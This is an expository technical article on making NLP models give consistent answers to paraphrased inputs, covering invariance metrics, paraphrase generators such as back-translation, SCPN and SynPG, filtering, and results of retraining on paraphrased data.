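# Training NLP models to give the same answer to paraphrases: augmentation, adversarial training and consistency losses

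## What paraphrase invariance means and how it is measured

Paraphrase invariance means that a language model's output stays the same when someone rewords its input without changing the meaning. Language models from roughly 2017 to 2022 often lacked it. In *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, Gan and Ng (2019) describe a model that read a passage about growth in subscriber numbers that had "flattened" elsewhere in Europe. When asked "What was happening to subscriber numbers in other areas of Europe?", the model correctly answered "flattened". When "happening to" was changed to "going on with", it answered "growth".

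Researchers have tried to fix this fault with three families of training methods. Paraphrase augmentation adds reworded examples to the training data. Adversarial training uses rewrites chosen because they fool the model. A consistency loss penalises the model for giving different outputs to an input and its paraphrase. To judge these methods, we need to define paraphrase invariance and measure it, and both are less straightforward than they seem.

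### The models and their training

Most of this work concerns supervised models, which learn from examples that people have labelled. A sentiment classifier, for instance, takes a film review x and returns a probability for each label, positive or negative. Its prediction f(x) is the label with the higher probability. In natural language inference, the input is a pair of sentences, and the label records whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

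Most reading comprehension models of the period extracted the answer as a span, a stretch of words from the passage. The standard dataset was SQuAD, for which crowd workers wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. A typical model output two probability distributions over the words of the passage, one for the start of the answer and one for its end. Scoring used either exact match or F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

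At the start of the period, many of these models were recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word and updates a running summary as it goes. BERT, a transformer network that Google researchers released in 2018, largely displaced them. It learns first from large amounts of unlabelled text (pretraining) and then from labelled examples of the task (fine-tuning).

Both kinds usually learn by minimising cross-entropy loss. For an input x with correct label y, the loss is −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y. The loss is zero when this probability is 1 and grows without limit as it approaches 0. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to lower the average loss over the training set.

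*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which presents a software library for attacking and training language models, gives an example of a BERT classifier that labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% probability. When "Perfect" was replaced with "Spotless", the classifier labelled the sentence negative with a probability that rounds to 100%. With positive as the correct label, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.01 for the first sentence and more than 5 for the second. But the second sentence contributes to training only if it is in the training set, and the ordinary loss does not compare the two outputs. An ordinary test set will often fail to reveal this problem too, because its sentences usually come from the same source as the training sentences and are phrased similarly.

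### A definition over a set that nobody can list

Let P(x) be the set of all rewordings of x that keep its meaning. A model is paraphrase invariant at x if

f(x) = f(x′) for every x′ in P(x),

and it is paraphrase invariant altogether if this holds at every x. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, define such a counterexample as an x′ that means the same as x and for which f(x) ≠ f(x′).

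This version concerns only the predicted label, so a model whose confidence in "positive" drops from 95% to 55% after a rewording still satisfies it. A stricter version would require the whole probability distribution to stay the same.

For training, a paraphrase "keeps its meaning" if the rewritten input still has the same correct answer. This requirement, called label preservation, can be looser than strict synonymy. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, use a problem about a man at a grocery till, where the task is to decide whether a new sentence makes it more likely that he is smiling. They accept "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a rewording of "The man got a discount" because, although the two sentences differ slightly in meaning, they have the same effect on how likely he is to be smiling.

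Even a narrow version of P(x) is far too large to check. If the only permitted change is to swap words for synonyms, a text of N words with M substitutes each has (M + 1)^N − 1 possible rewrites (Yoo and Qi, 2021, *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*). A twenty-word sentence with eight substitutes per word has about 10^19. For film reviews in the IMDB dataset, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, found a median of 10^31 rewrites and a maximum of 10^271. These counts leave out every paraphrase that changes the word order or the number of words.

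Size is the lesser difficulty, I would say, if one could at least recognise a member of the set on sight.

 Nobody has an exact test for that either. Ribeiro and colleagues substitute a score from translation systems. They translate x into other languages and back, and compare the probability that this process yields x′ with the probability that it yields x itself:

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x)).

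They count x′ as equivalent when S exceeds a threshold set from crowd workers' judgements. The division matters because raw probabilities are not comparable between sentences. When a sentence has many good paraphrases, each one gets a lower probability.

Similarity of meaning is also not transitive. If f(x) = f(x′) and f(x′) = f(x″), then f(x) = f(x″), but a series of small changes in wording can add up to a large change in meaning. Jia and colleagues considered making a model treat neighbouring words in a list of near-synonyms as identical. When they followed the links from word to word, 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary fell into a single class, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They therefore define the permitted substitutions relative to the original sentence and do not use one rewrite as the starting point for another.

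In practice, every method replaces P(x) with the output of a paraphrase generator, which can be a translation system, a trained rewriting model or a set of rules. In a test set, people can write the paraphrases instead. Paraphrase invariance is therefore always measured against a particular source of paraphrases, and the choice of source affects the score. When Srikanth and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, its answers were more consistent on machine-made paraphrases than on human ones in three of four datasets. The human paraphrases also differed more from the original in vocabulary and syntax.

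### Counting failures

Clean accuracy is accuracy on the unmodified test set. It is the baseline for the other measures, and a method that improves robustness is of little use if it greatly reduces clean accuracy.

The flip rate is the share of initially correct predictions that become wrong after rewording. Ribeiro and colleagues computed it for simple replacement rules. In a reading comprehension model, contracting "What is" and similar openings to "What's" flipped 2% of the correct answers, and doubling the question mark flipped 3%. Four such rules, including one that changed "color" to "colour", together flipped more than 10% of the predictions of a model that answers questions about images.

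These figures come from one fixed change per question, and they rise if the model is tested on several rewordings of each one. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) calls an example broken if the model is right on the original and wrong on at least one paraphrase, using ten candidate paraphrases per sentence. A flip rate is hard to interpret without the number of rewordings tried. It also leaves out cases where a rewording turns a wrong answer into a right one.

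An attack goes further and searches for a meaning-preserving rewrite on which the model errs. Its attack success rate is the share of attacked items for which the search succeeds, but papers differ over what belongs in the denominator. *SemRoDe* (2024), a paper on defences against word substitution, skips items that the model already gets wrong. On that convention the rate follows directly from two accuracies, as *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) also has it:

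attack success rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy.

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) instead divides by the number of all texts attempted, but it is unclear whether this includes the skipped texts. The difference can be large. Morris and colleagues report that an LSTM sentiment classifier's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 2.2% under TextFooler, an attack that swaps in synonyms. The attack's success rate is 97% if the denominator includes only the texts the model originally classified correctly, and 75% if it includes the whole test set. Under BAE, an attack that uses BERT to generate substitutes, the same classifier kept 25.5% accuracy, which gives a success rate of 67% by the first method.

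Robust accuracy is the share of test items that the model answers correctly under every rewrite tried, which avoids the problem of the denominator. When an attack supplies the rewrites, it is the same as accuracy under attack. Trying more rewrites can lower this figure but not raise it. Jia and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm that kept a population of 60 candidate rewrites per review and recombined them over 40 rounds. It reduced a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB from 89% on the original reviews to 7.9%. Because the algorithm tried only a small fraction of the possible substitutions, 7.9% is an upper bound on robust accuracy over all of them. A lower bound requires a mathematical guarantee that also covers the untested rewrites.

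### Being consistent and being correct

A classifier that answers "positive" to every input is perfectly paraphrase invariant but useless. The definition f(x) = f(x′) does not involve the right answer, whereas flip rate and robust accuracy both do. Srikanth and colleagues proposed paraphrastic consistency (P_C), a measure to be read alongside accuracy. It is the probability that a model gets two phrasings of the same problem either both right or both wrong.

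To estimate it, they collect a bucket of paraphrases for each problem and let θ_b be the share of the bucket that the model gets right. Two phrasings drawn from the bucket are both right with probability θ_b² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ_b)². Averaging over buckets gives

P_C = E[θ_b² + (1 − θ_b)²] = 1 − 2E[θ_b(1 − θ_b)].

θ_b(1 − θ_b) is the variance in correctness within a bucket, the part that comes from phrasing alone. P_C reaches 1 when every bucket is wholly right or wholly wrong. For a model with overall accuracy A, the minimum is 1 − 2A(1 − A), which occurs when all buckets have the same accuracy. At 80% accuracy, P_C can therefore lie anywhere from 0.68 to 1, so a P_C of 0.7 is close to the minimum for that model but well above the minimum of 0.5 for a model at chance on a binary task.

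With two possible labels, two predictions that are both right or both wrong must be the same. With more than two, a model can give two different wrong answers and still count as consistent, so P_C becomes a weaker requirement than invariance.

The study that proposed the measure used 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 commonsense reasoning problems, and one of its authors checked every paraphrase. After a correction for how the problems were sampled, RoBERTa had an accuracy of 84.6% and a P_C of 90.1% on one of the four datasets. By the formulas above, phrasing accounts for about 38% of the variance in whether its answers were right. On another dataset, a bag-of-words model (one that ignores most word order) and an LSTM both had a P_C of 100% with accuracies of about 52%, barely better than guessing.

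Training on the task improved accuracy but not consistency. Srikanth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on growing shares of the training data, from 1% to all of it. With 5% or less, the model gave every problem the same label, so it was highly consistent. As it learned to tell problems apart, its accuracy rose and its P_C fell. More pretraining raised both accuracy and P_C, and consistency rose fastest up to about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

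One possible cause of the inconsistency was annotation artifacts, phrasing that crowd workers happened to use more often with one label. A model that relied on such a cue would make errors when a paraphrase removed it. To test this, the researchers trained a model on only part of each problem and separated the problems it could solve, where a cue was likely, from those it could not. RoBERTa was inconsistent on both groups, so artifacts cannot fully explain the inconsistency.

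### One accuracy, two models

Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with an original phrasing and three rewordings, and two models each score 90% on the originals and on each set of rewordings. The first model fails the same ten questions in every phrasing, so it answers all four phrasings correctly for 90% of the questions. The second makes its errors independently, with a 10% chance of error on each phrasing, so its chance of answering all four phrasings of a question correctly is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

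| Measure | Errors on the same ten questions | Independent errors (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Flip rate, one rewording | 0% | 10% |
| Attack success rate, best of three rewordings | 0% | 27% |
| Robust accuracy, all four phrasings | 90% | 66% |
| P_C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Independence is not even the worst case. If the 40 wrong answers fell on 40 different questions, robust accuracy would be 60%.

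Real models fall between the two columns. *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2019) collected three human rewordings for each of 40,504 questions about images. One of the strongest models it tested answered 64.9% of individual phrasings correctly and got all four phrasings right for 39.9% of questions. That second figure would have been about 18% if errors were independent across phrasings, and 64.9% if the model always got either all four phrasings right or all four wrong. Some questions were hard for the model however they were worded, but many of its failures depended on the wording.

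### Where training can intervene

The methods differ in which part of training they change. A single objective for one example, with x′ as a paraphrase of x, has room for all of them:

L(θ, x, y) + α L(θ, x′, y) + λ D(p(· | x), p(· | x′)).

L is the cross-entropy loss, and D, often the KL divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The weights α and λ set how much each added term counts. In ordinary training, α = λ = 0.

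Paraphrase augmentation changes the training data. It includes the second term and takes x′ from a generator that does not target the model's current weaknesses. The paraphrase inherits the label y, so if the rewording changes the correct answer, the model trains on a wrong label.

Adversarial training can use the same two terms but finds x′ differently. In Yoo and Qi's version, α is 1 and an attack picks x′ by searching against the current model. The search takes far more computation than drawing a paraphrase at random, and it has to be repeated as the parameters change, because a rewrite that was hard for an earlier version of the model may not be hard for the updated one.

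A consistency loss adds the third term. Because this term does not contain the label y, it can be computed on unlabelled text, but it also cannot measure whether the model's answers are correct. A model that gives the same output for every input reduces the term to zero, and only the cross-entropy on labelled examples penalizes that solution.

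## How training paraphrases are generated and filtered

Few projects can pay people to reword a whole training set, so most researchers use a paraphrase generator. The generator determines which rewordings the model is trained on. Back-translation, for instance, mostly replaces words, so its output contains few sentences with a new structure. Every generator also produces some rewrites that change the meaning.

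### Back-translation

Back-translation paraphrases a sentence by translating it into another language, called the pivot, and back. Yu, Dohan and colleagues (2018) used it in *QANet* to enlarge the SQuAD training set. Their English-to-French system writes a translation word by word using beam search, which keeps the k most probable partial translations at each step and ends with k complete ones. A French-to-English system then translates each of these in k ways, which gives k² paraphrases per sentence, or 25 with k = 5.

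Yu and colleagues reworded the passages, replacing each sentence with one of its 25 versions, chosen at random. They left the questions unchanged to avoid accidentally altering their meaning. The new data therefore did not train the model on reworded questions, which caused the errors in the model that Gan and Ng describe.

Rewording a passage can also change the answer, which is a span of the passage. Yu and colleagues searched each new sentence for the words whose letter pairs best matched the original answer, and dropped the paraphrase if no candidate scored above a threshold. In their example, "Department of Pre-Professional Studies" became "Department of Preparatory Studies", which is the wrong name but is still in the right place in the passage.

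The pivot language seems to matter less than the kind of text. Wieting and Gimpel (2017), in *ParaNMT-50M*, cite earlier work that found little difference between Czech, German and French but much larger differences between text domains. Using more pivot languages does produce more data. *Data Augmentation for Biomedical Factoid Question Answering* (2022) back-translated either the question or the text snippet of each training example and discarded any result identical to the original. French alone gave 4,901 new examples, and adding Spanish and German raised the total to 15,593.

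The method of choosing words has a larger effect on variety. Beam search favours the most common phrasing, whereas sampling draws each word at random according to the probability the system gives it. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) compared the two methods for generating translation training data rather than paraphrases. The perplexity of a simple language model, which is lower for more predictable text, was 75 on human sentences, 72 on beam search output and 500 on sampled output. Sampling from only the ten most probable words at each step gave 87.

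Sampled text is richer partly because it contains mistakes. One sampled translation opened with "Mr President", which had no counterpart in the German source. In an example from *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), unrestricted sampling added a second sentence unrelated to the input, while restricted sampling varied the wording but stayed accurate.

A temperature setting τ allows finer control. If the system gives word w a score z_w, it samples w with probability proportional to exp(z_w / τ). As τ approaches 0, it always picks the top-scoring word, and at τ = 1 it samples from its unmodified probabilities. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) tried several settings for text classification with French as the pivot. A temperature of 0 gave valid but identical paraphrases, and a temperature of 1 gave varied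 but "barely readable" ones. Values from 0.7 to 0.9 worked best.

### ParaNMT-50M and its successors

Wieting and Gimpel generated paraphrases by translating in only one direction. They took CzEng, a corpus of matching Czech and English sentences drawn largely from film subtitles, and machine-translated the Czech side into English. They then paired each translation with the English sentence already in the corpus. One pair is "so, what's half an hour?" and "half an hour won't kill you." The translation took more than 10,000 GPU hours and produced over 50 million pairs.

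Wieting and Gimpel chose CzEng over three other corpora because its sentences were short and varied in structure. The European Parliament proceedings had the least varied vocabulary and syntax of the four.

Each pair's similarity score, used to estimate its quality, is the cosine of the angle between the two sentences' average word vectors. Two experts then rated 100 pairs from each of five score bands. The last column of the table shows the share of three-word sequences in the shorter sentence that also appear in the longer one.

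| Similarity score | Pairs (millions) | Same meaning | Roughly equivalent | Not equivalent | Shared three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.2 | 4.0 | 2% | 6% | 92% | 0% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 3.8 | 15% | 32% | 53% | 2% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 6.9 | 33% | 45% | 22% | 7% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 14.4 | 56% | 43% | 1% | 17% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 18.0 | 86% | 13% | 1% | 35% |

Weighting these ratings by band size gives an estimate of about 26 million pairs with the same meaning. Wieting and Gimpel estimate roughly 30 million. A grammar check would not have found the bad pairs, because 94 of the 100 translations in the lowest band were fluent. Many of the errors in that band came from mismatched sentence pairs in the original corpus.

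ParaNMT-50M has one paraphrase per sentence, but Hu, Rudinger and colleagues (2019) built a similar collection, ParaBank, with several. They made the translation system use or avoid particular words, so that one Czech sentence yielded different English versions. These versions could still be trivial variants of one another. *Large-scale, Diverse, Paraphrastic Bitexts via Sampling and Clustering* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2019) aimed to fix this with ParaBank 2.

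For each Czech sentence, the ParaBank 2 procedure samples 150 English translations. It chooses each word from the ten most probable and discourages the use of some randomly chosen words from the existing English sentence. A second system then computes how probable the Czech sentence is given each translation, which penalises omissions because the original is harder to recover from a translation that leaves something out. The procedure groups the remaining candidates by edit distance, discards the group nearest the existing English sentence, and keeps up to five of the best candidates from the other groups.

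Human raters scored the top-ranked paraphrases at 84.4 out of 100 for similarity of meaning, the fifth-ranked ones at 81.7 and ParaNMT's at 83.2. Vocabulary overlap with the English original was 38% for the top-ranked paraphrases, 33% for the fifth-ranked ones and 49% for ParaNMT's. A better search can therefore make paraphrases considerably more varied with little loss of meaning.

### Changing the syntax with SCPN

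Iyyer and colleagues wanted paraphrases with a different sentence structure, which back-translation often leaves unchanged. They compared sentences by template, the top two levels of the parse tree that divides a sentence into phrases. "She drove home." has the template S → NP VP, a sentence made of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. In their test, 28.7% of back-translations had the same template as the input. In their examples, back-translation mostly swaps words, such as "weakness" for "frailty" and, less accurately, "recklessness" for "ruthlessness".

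Iyyer and colleagues' syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN) takes a sentence and a target parse and generates a paraphrase with that structure. To train it, they parsed the sentence pairs in ParaNMT-50M. For each pair, they treated one sentence as the input and the other as the target, and the network learned to produce the target from the input and the target's parse. They used each pair in both directions.

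A user who wants a new paraphrase does not have its full parse, only an idea of the general form. When the researchers gave SCPN a bare template, it often lost the meaning and wrote short, formulaic sentences. They therefore trained a second network, the parse generator, which takes the input's parse and a template and fills in the rest of the tree. Rewording a sentence then has three steps:

1. The user picks a template.
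2. The parse generator expands it into a full parse.
3. SCPN writes a sentence to fit that parse.

Iyyer and colleagues drew their templates from the 20 most frequent in ParaNMT-50M. The parse generator followed the template 99.9% of the time, but SCPN's final sentence matched it only 51.6% of the time. When SCPN was given the true parse of a known paraphrase instead, its sentence matched 64.5% of the time.

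SCPN turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". The words are almost the same but the order has changed, whereas back-translation mostly changes the words. SCPN's typical errors come from forcing a sentence into an unsuitable template. For example, "You seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" became "look at the time the thief comes". SCPN also drops material. Its paraphrase of one film review left out the opening description of the film as "moody, heartbreaking".

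Crowd workers rated 100 outputs from each generator, all of which had a changed template and had passed the automatic filters. They judged 18.3% of SCPN's outputs and 17.7% of the back-translations not to be paraphrases at all.

### SynPG, which needs no paraphrase pairs

SCPN depends on millions of paraphrase pairs, which few languages or specialist fields have. Huang and Chang (2021), in *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs*, present SynPG, which learns from single sentences. In training, it receives the words of a sentence without their order, plus the sentence's parse, and has to rebuild the sentence x. The loss is

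−Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | unordered words, parse, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁).

To produce a paraphrase, the user keeps the input words and supplies a different parse. A separate parse generator can produce the full parse from a template, as in SCPN.

Removing the word order makes the training work. A network given the original sentence intact could rebuild it by copying, without using the parse. Huang and Chang trained such a network, and its outputs matched the target template 33.5% of the time, about the same as copying the input (33.6%). SynPG matched it 71.0% of the time and SCPN 83.9%.

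This kind of training also encourages SynPG to reuse the input's words. To counter this, Huang and Chang removed each word with 40% probability during training, so that the network had to supply the missing words. Higher removal rates made it follow templates more closely but preserve less of the meaning.

SynPG receives a sentence's words as an unordered list, which is the same for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". It therefore has to infer who did what from patterns in its training text. It also adds words to fit a template, as when it rewrote "she doesn't keep pictures from her childhood" to begin with "perhaps". Such an addition would rarely change a text's topic, but it could change whether one sentence entails another.

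Human raters found that 23.7% of SynPG's outputs were not paraphrases and a further 32.0% were paraphrases with grammatical errors, compared with 14.0% and 22.4% for back-translation. However, 28.9% of SynPG's outputs were grammatical paraphrases that also matched the template of the requested parse, versus 11.0% for back-translation.

### Rules induced from a model's errors

The generators described so far do not use the model being trained. Ribeiro and colleagues instead start from rewordings that the model gets wrong and turn them into general replacement rules, which they call semantically equivalent adversarial rules (SEARs).

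The procedure starts with a sentence x that the model classifies correctly. English–French and English–Portuguese translation systems generate rewordings x′, each with the semantic score S(x, x′) defined earlier. The threshold for equivalence is only 0.0008, because the systems are usually far more likely to repeat x exactly than to produce any one paraphrase.

If the model errs when "What color is it?" becomes "Which color is it?", the smallest rule that describes the change is What → Which. The procedure also proposes rules that include context, such as What color → Which color, or parts of speech, such as What NOUN → Which NOUN. It then keeps only the rules that preserve meaning, as judged by S, in at least 90% of the sentences to which they apply. What → Which fails because it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?".

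From the remaining rules, the procedure looks for a small set R that maximises

Σₓ max_{r ∈ R} S(x, r(x)) · SEA(x, r(x)),

where r(x) is the sentence after rule r, and SEA is 1 if the rewrite is equivalent and changes the model's prediction, and 0 otherwise. Because the formula counts only the best rule for each sentence, a rule earns nothing for repeating what another already covers. Finding the best set is computationally hard. Adding the most useful rule one at a time guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum.

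People make the final selection after automatic filtering. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 20 rules for each task to 26 people with graduate-level training in machine learning or language processing. On average, they accepted 17.32 rules for sentiment analysis but only 8.69 for questions about images. Rejected rules included on → in and the ungrammatical are → is. The automatic score did not penalise changes of preposition enough, and it favoured common words. By this test, more than half of the 20 rules for image questions would have been unsuitable for training, although they had passed the automatic filter.

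Accepted rules are easy to inspect and apply to a whole training set, but they cover only small edits. The model-specific rewordings they were derived from differed from the originals by an average of 6.2 characters for questions about images and 9.0 for sentiment examples. Human-written rewordings that fooled the same models differed by an average of 18.1 and 43.3 characters, respectively.

### Word substitution

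A simpler generator replaces individual words and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. *Data Augmentation Approaches in Natural Language Processing* (Li, Hou and Che, 2021) surveys three sources of replacement words.

The oldest source of replacement words is a thesaurus such as WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. A program picks some words at random and replaces each with a listed synonym. Some versions are more likely to choose closer synonyms. However, a thesaurus lists synonyms for every sense of a word, and the program does not check which sense the sentence uses.

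Word embeddings, which are vectors learned from text, provide more substitutes. Words that occur in similar contexts have vectors that are close together, so the program replaces a word with one of its nearest neighbours. The new word may not fit the sentence. Li and colleagues give the example of "Being late is terrible", which became "Being behind are bad".

A masked language model such as BERT uses the rest of the sentence to predict which words could replace a hidden one. This reduces the trouble with ambiguous words, but a word can fit the gap and still reverse the meaning. In "the acting was ___", both "superb" and "dreadful" are plausible. To address this, Li and colleagues describe fine-tuning BERT to fill gaps given the label as well as the sentence, so that a positive review is more likely to receive a positive word.

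Substitutions from all three sources barely change the syntax, and errors accumulate as the program replaces more words. Some attacks also use such lists but search for the substitutions that most damage the model's prediction.

For some tasks, replacing words can change a text's meaning without changing its label. Xie and colleagues used such replacements for topic classification, where a few keywords usually determine the label. They scored each word with TF-IDF, which is high for words that are frequent in one text but rare elsewhere. Words with low scores were the most likely to be replaced with other uninformative words. The result need not be a paraphrase, so training on it teaches the model to ignore certain words more than to recognise rewordings.

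*Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) included completely random replacement among its methods, on the idea that variety might matter more than keeping every label correct.

### Large language models

A large language model can paraphrase on request, without a parser or a pivot language. Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025), in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, compared this approach with back-translation on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled with emotions. They added examples for the five rarest emotions, which had 75 to 291 comments each, then fine-tuned two classifiers, DistilBERT and LaBSE.

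They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for paraphrases, either one at a time or several at once. For back-translation, they used ten pivot languages with each of several systems, including the commercial translator DeepL and the GPT models. They measured difference in wording by Jaccard dissimilarity, 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are the sets of words in the original and the rewrite. They measured similarity of meaning by the cosine between sentence vectors. As a baseline, they copied the existing comments. The last two columns below show F1 averaged over the rare emotions.

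| Method | Difference in wording | Similarity of meaning | F1, DistilBERT | F1, LaBSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added data | – | – | 0.174 | 0.211 |
| Copies, fivefold | – | – | 0.307 | 0.327 |
| GPT-4 paraphrases, one at a time | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.307 | 0.313 |
| GPT-3.5 paraphrases, several at once, as many as possible kept | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.266 | 0.388 |
| Back-translation, DeepL | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.387 | 0.377 |
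| Back-translation, GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.313 | 0.341 |
| Back-translation, GPT-4-turbo | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.313 | 0.309 |

The language models changed more of the wording than DeepL did and preserved less of the meaning. DeepL's back-translations gave the best result for DistilBERT and nearly the best for LaBSE. But copying accounts for much of the improvement. For each classifier, only one of the six prompting methods Radliński and colleagues used matched or beat fivefold copying, and that method was different for each classifier.

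The GPT-4-turbo back-translations are further reason to doubt that the paraphrases themselves caused the improvement. Their similarity score of 0.15 means many had little to do with the original comments, yet F1 still rose well above the baseline. Much of the benefit probably came from giving rare emotions more weight in training. The experiment also measured accuracy only on ordinary test comments, so it does not show which generator would make a classifier more consistent across paraphrases.

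### Filtering, and what it removes

Most of these generators produce more paraphrases than researchers need, so researchers can discard the bad ones. Iyyer and colleagues required SCPN's outputs to have an n-gram overlap with the input (a measure of shared short word sequences) of at least 0.5 and a similarity score of at least 0.7. Huang and Chang used the same similarity threshold for SynPG but lowered the minimum overlap to 0.3, which allows more new wording.

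Both filters can miss changes in meaning. The score used for ParaNMT-50M averages word vectors, which ignores word order, so it cannot detect that the subject and object have been swapped. Dropping a "not" leaves most of the word sequences intact and may barely change the average, so the rewrite can pass both filters even though its label is now wrong.

Stricter thresholds also remove good paraphrases. In ParaNMT-50M, the score band with the most reliable pairs also had the most shared wording, so a filter that keeps only this band favours near-copies. Near-copies are the safest examples to label, but they add the least for a model that already handles small changes. Loosening the search risks producing bad paraphrases instead. When Iyyer and colleagues tried a version of beam search designed for variety, crowd workers rated 49% of its back-translations as not being paraphrases.

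Human annotators can check directly whether a paraphrase keeps its original label. Iyyer and colleagues took 100 paraphrases per generator, all of which had changed a classifier's correct prediction, and asked three crowd workers to label each one. On SST, a set of film review sentences, the workers' labels matched the original label for 77.1% of SCPN's paraphrases and 68.1% of the back-translations. On SICK, an entailment dataset of short, simple sentences, the figures were 77.7% for SCPN and 81.0% for back-translation. With 100 examples per generator, chance could explain much of either gap.

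These validity rates probably understate the quality of a generator's whole output. A paraphrase that turns a positive review into a negative one should change the classifier's prediction, so such errors are over-represented among paraphrases that change predictions. Adversarial training selects these paraphrases, so it also tends to select mislabelled ones. Paraphrase augmentation uses the generator's output without this selection, so its training data should contain a smaller share of wrong labels.

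## Retraining on paraphrased examples

After generating and filtering paraphrases, researchers can add them to the training set and retrain the model. This requires no change to the model or the training code. In studies from 2018 and 2019, retrained models usually made fewer errors on reworded inputs and kept nearly all of their clean accuracy. Retraining removed anywhere from almost none to about 90% of the errors. These studies tested the models on the same kinds of rewording used in training.

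### The augmented objective

Suppose a training set has n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), and a generator supplies k paraphrases xᵢ₁′, …, xᵢₖ′ of each input xᵢ. Paraphrase augmentation minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ [ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + (α/k) Σⱼ L(θ, xᵢⱼ′, yᵢ) ],

where L is the cross-entropy loss and each paraphrase keeps the original's label yᵢ.

With a weight of α = 1, the k paraphrases of an example together count as much as the original. The simplest approach, pooling all the sentences in one training set, amounts to α = k. Huang and Chang added four paraphrases for every training example, so machine-written sentences carried 80% of the weight. Gan and Ng added 25,000 paraphrased questions to SQuAD's roughly 88,000 training questions, so paraphrases made up a little over a fifth of the total. A smaller α limits the harm from mislabelled paraphrases but weakens the effect of the good ones. Iyyer and colleagues mentioned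 this option but did not try it.

### What the model can learn from the added examples

The objective rewards the model for giving the label y to both x and x′, but it doesn't compare the model's outputs for the two. The outputs will still agree if the model assigns y a probability close to 1 in both cases. Whether they also agree for new sentences and their paraphrases depends on what the model has learned from the paraphrases in training.

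A model retrained on paraphrases may simply learn words or constructions that its training data lacked. The image-question model that Ribeiro and colleagues studied was trained only on questions beginning with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How". Changing "What" to "Which" before a noun flipped 3.9% of its correct answers. Changing "color" to "colour" flipped 2.2%, probably because the dataset used American spelling. Adding training questions with "Which" and "colour" would fill these gaps the way any new data does. Gan and Ng similarly blamed the errors of reading comprehension models on too little variety in how the training questions were phrased.

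Training on paraphrases can also teach a model to rely less on cues unrelated to the answer. Suppose "flick" appears mostly in negative film reviews, and a generator often replaces it with "film". The label stays the same without the word, so the word becomes a less useful cue. *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018) describes two effects of this kind. Augmentation averages an example's features over its variants and penalises variation among them.

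Both effects follow from a short calculation for a two-class model that scores an input by a weighted sum of fixed features, w·φ(x). Let φ̄ be the average feature vector over the variants of x, and let Σ be their covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. Write ℓ for the loss as a function of the score. Expanding ℓ around the average score gives

E[ℓ(w·φ(x′))] ≈ ℓ(w·φ̄) + ½ ℓ″(w·φ̄) wᵀΣw.

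The first term is the loss on the averaged features. In the second, wᵀΣw is the variance of the model's score across the variants, so training on paraphrases indirectly penalizes differences between their scores. For cross-entropy loss, ℓ″ equals p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for one of the two classes. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the penalty nearly disappears once the model is confident, whether it is right or wrong.

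The penalty applies only to features that the generator varies. If a generator swaps words but always keeps the order of the clauses, Σ is zero for clause order, and the model can keep relying on it without penalty. The formula is only a rough guide for neural networks, because their features change during training, but it gives a reason to expect the largest gains on rewordings that resemble those in the training data.

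A flexible network can also improve by learning the phrasings and mistakes typical of the paraphrase generator. It can then label that generator's sentences correctly without getting better at handling rewordings by people. On a test set from the same generator, this would look like an improvement in robustness.

### Results from 2018 and 2019

Iyyer and colleagues tested augmentation with SCPN, which changes sentence structure, and with back-translation, which mostly replaces words. They trained a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each sentence in both directions, on film review sentences (SST) and on the entailment dataset SICK. For each held-out sentence, they compared rewrites from ten SCPN templates with the ten most probable back-translations. In SICK, where each example has two sentences, they reworded only the first. An example counted as broken if at least one paraphrase changed the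 network's answer from right to wrong. They then paraphrased the training sets with the same templates and retrained the network.

| Generator | Dataset | Clean accuracy, before → after | Broken examples, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN | SST | 83.1% → 83.0% | 41.8% → 31.4% |
| Back-translation | SST | 83.1% → 82.3% | 20.2% → 20.0% |
| SCPN | SICK | 82.1% → 82.7% | 33.8% → 19.8% |
| Back-translation | SICK | 82.1% → 82.0% | 20.4% → 11.2% |

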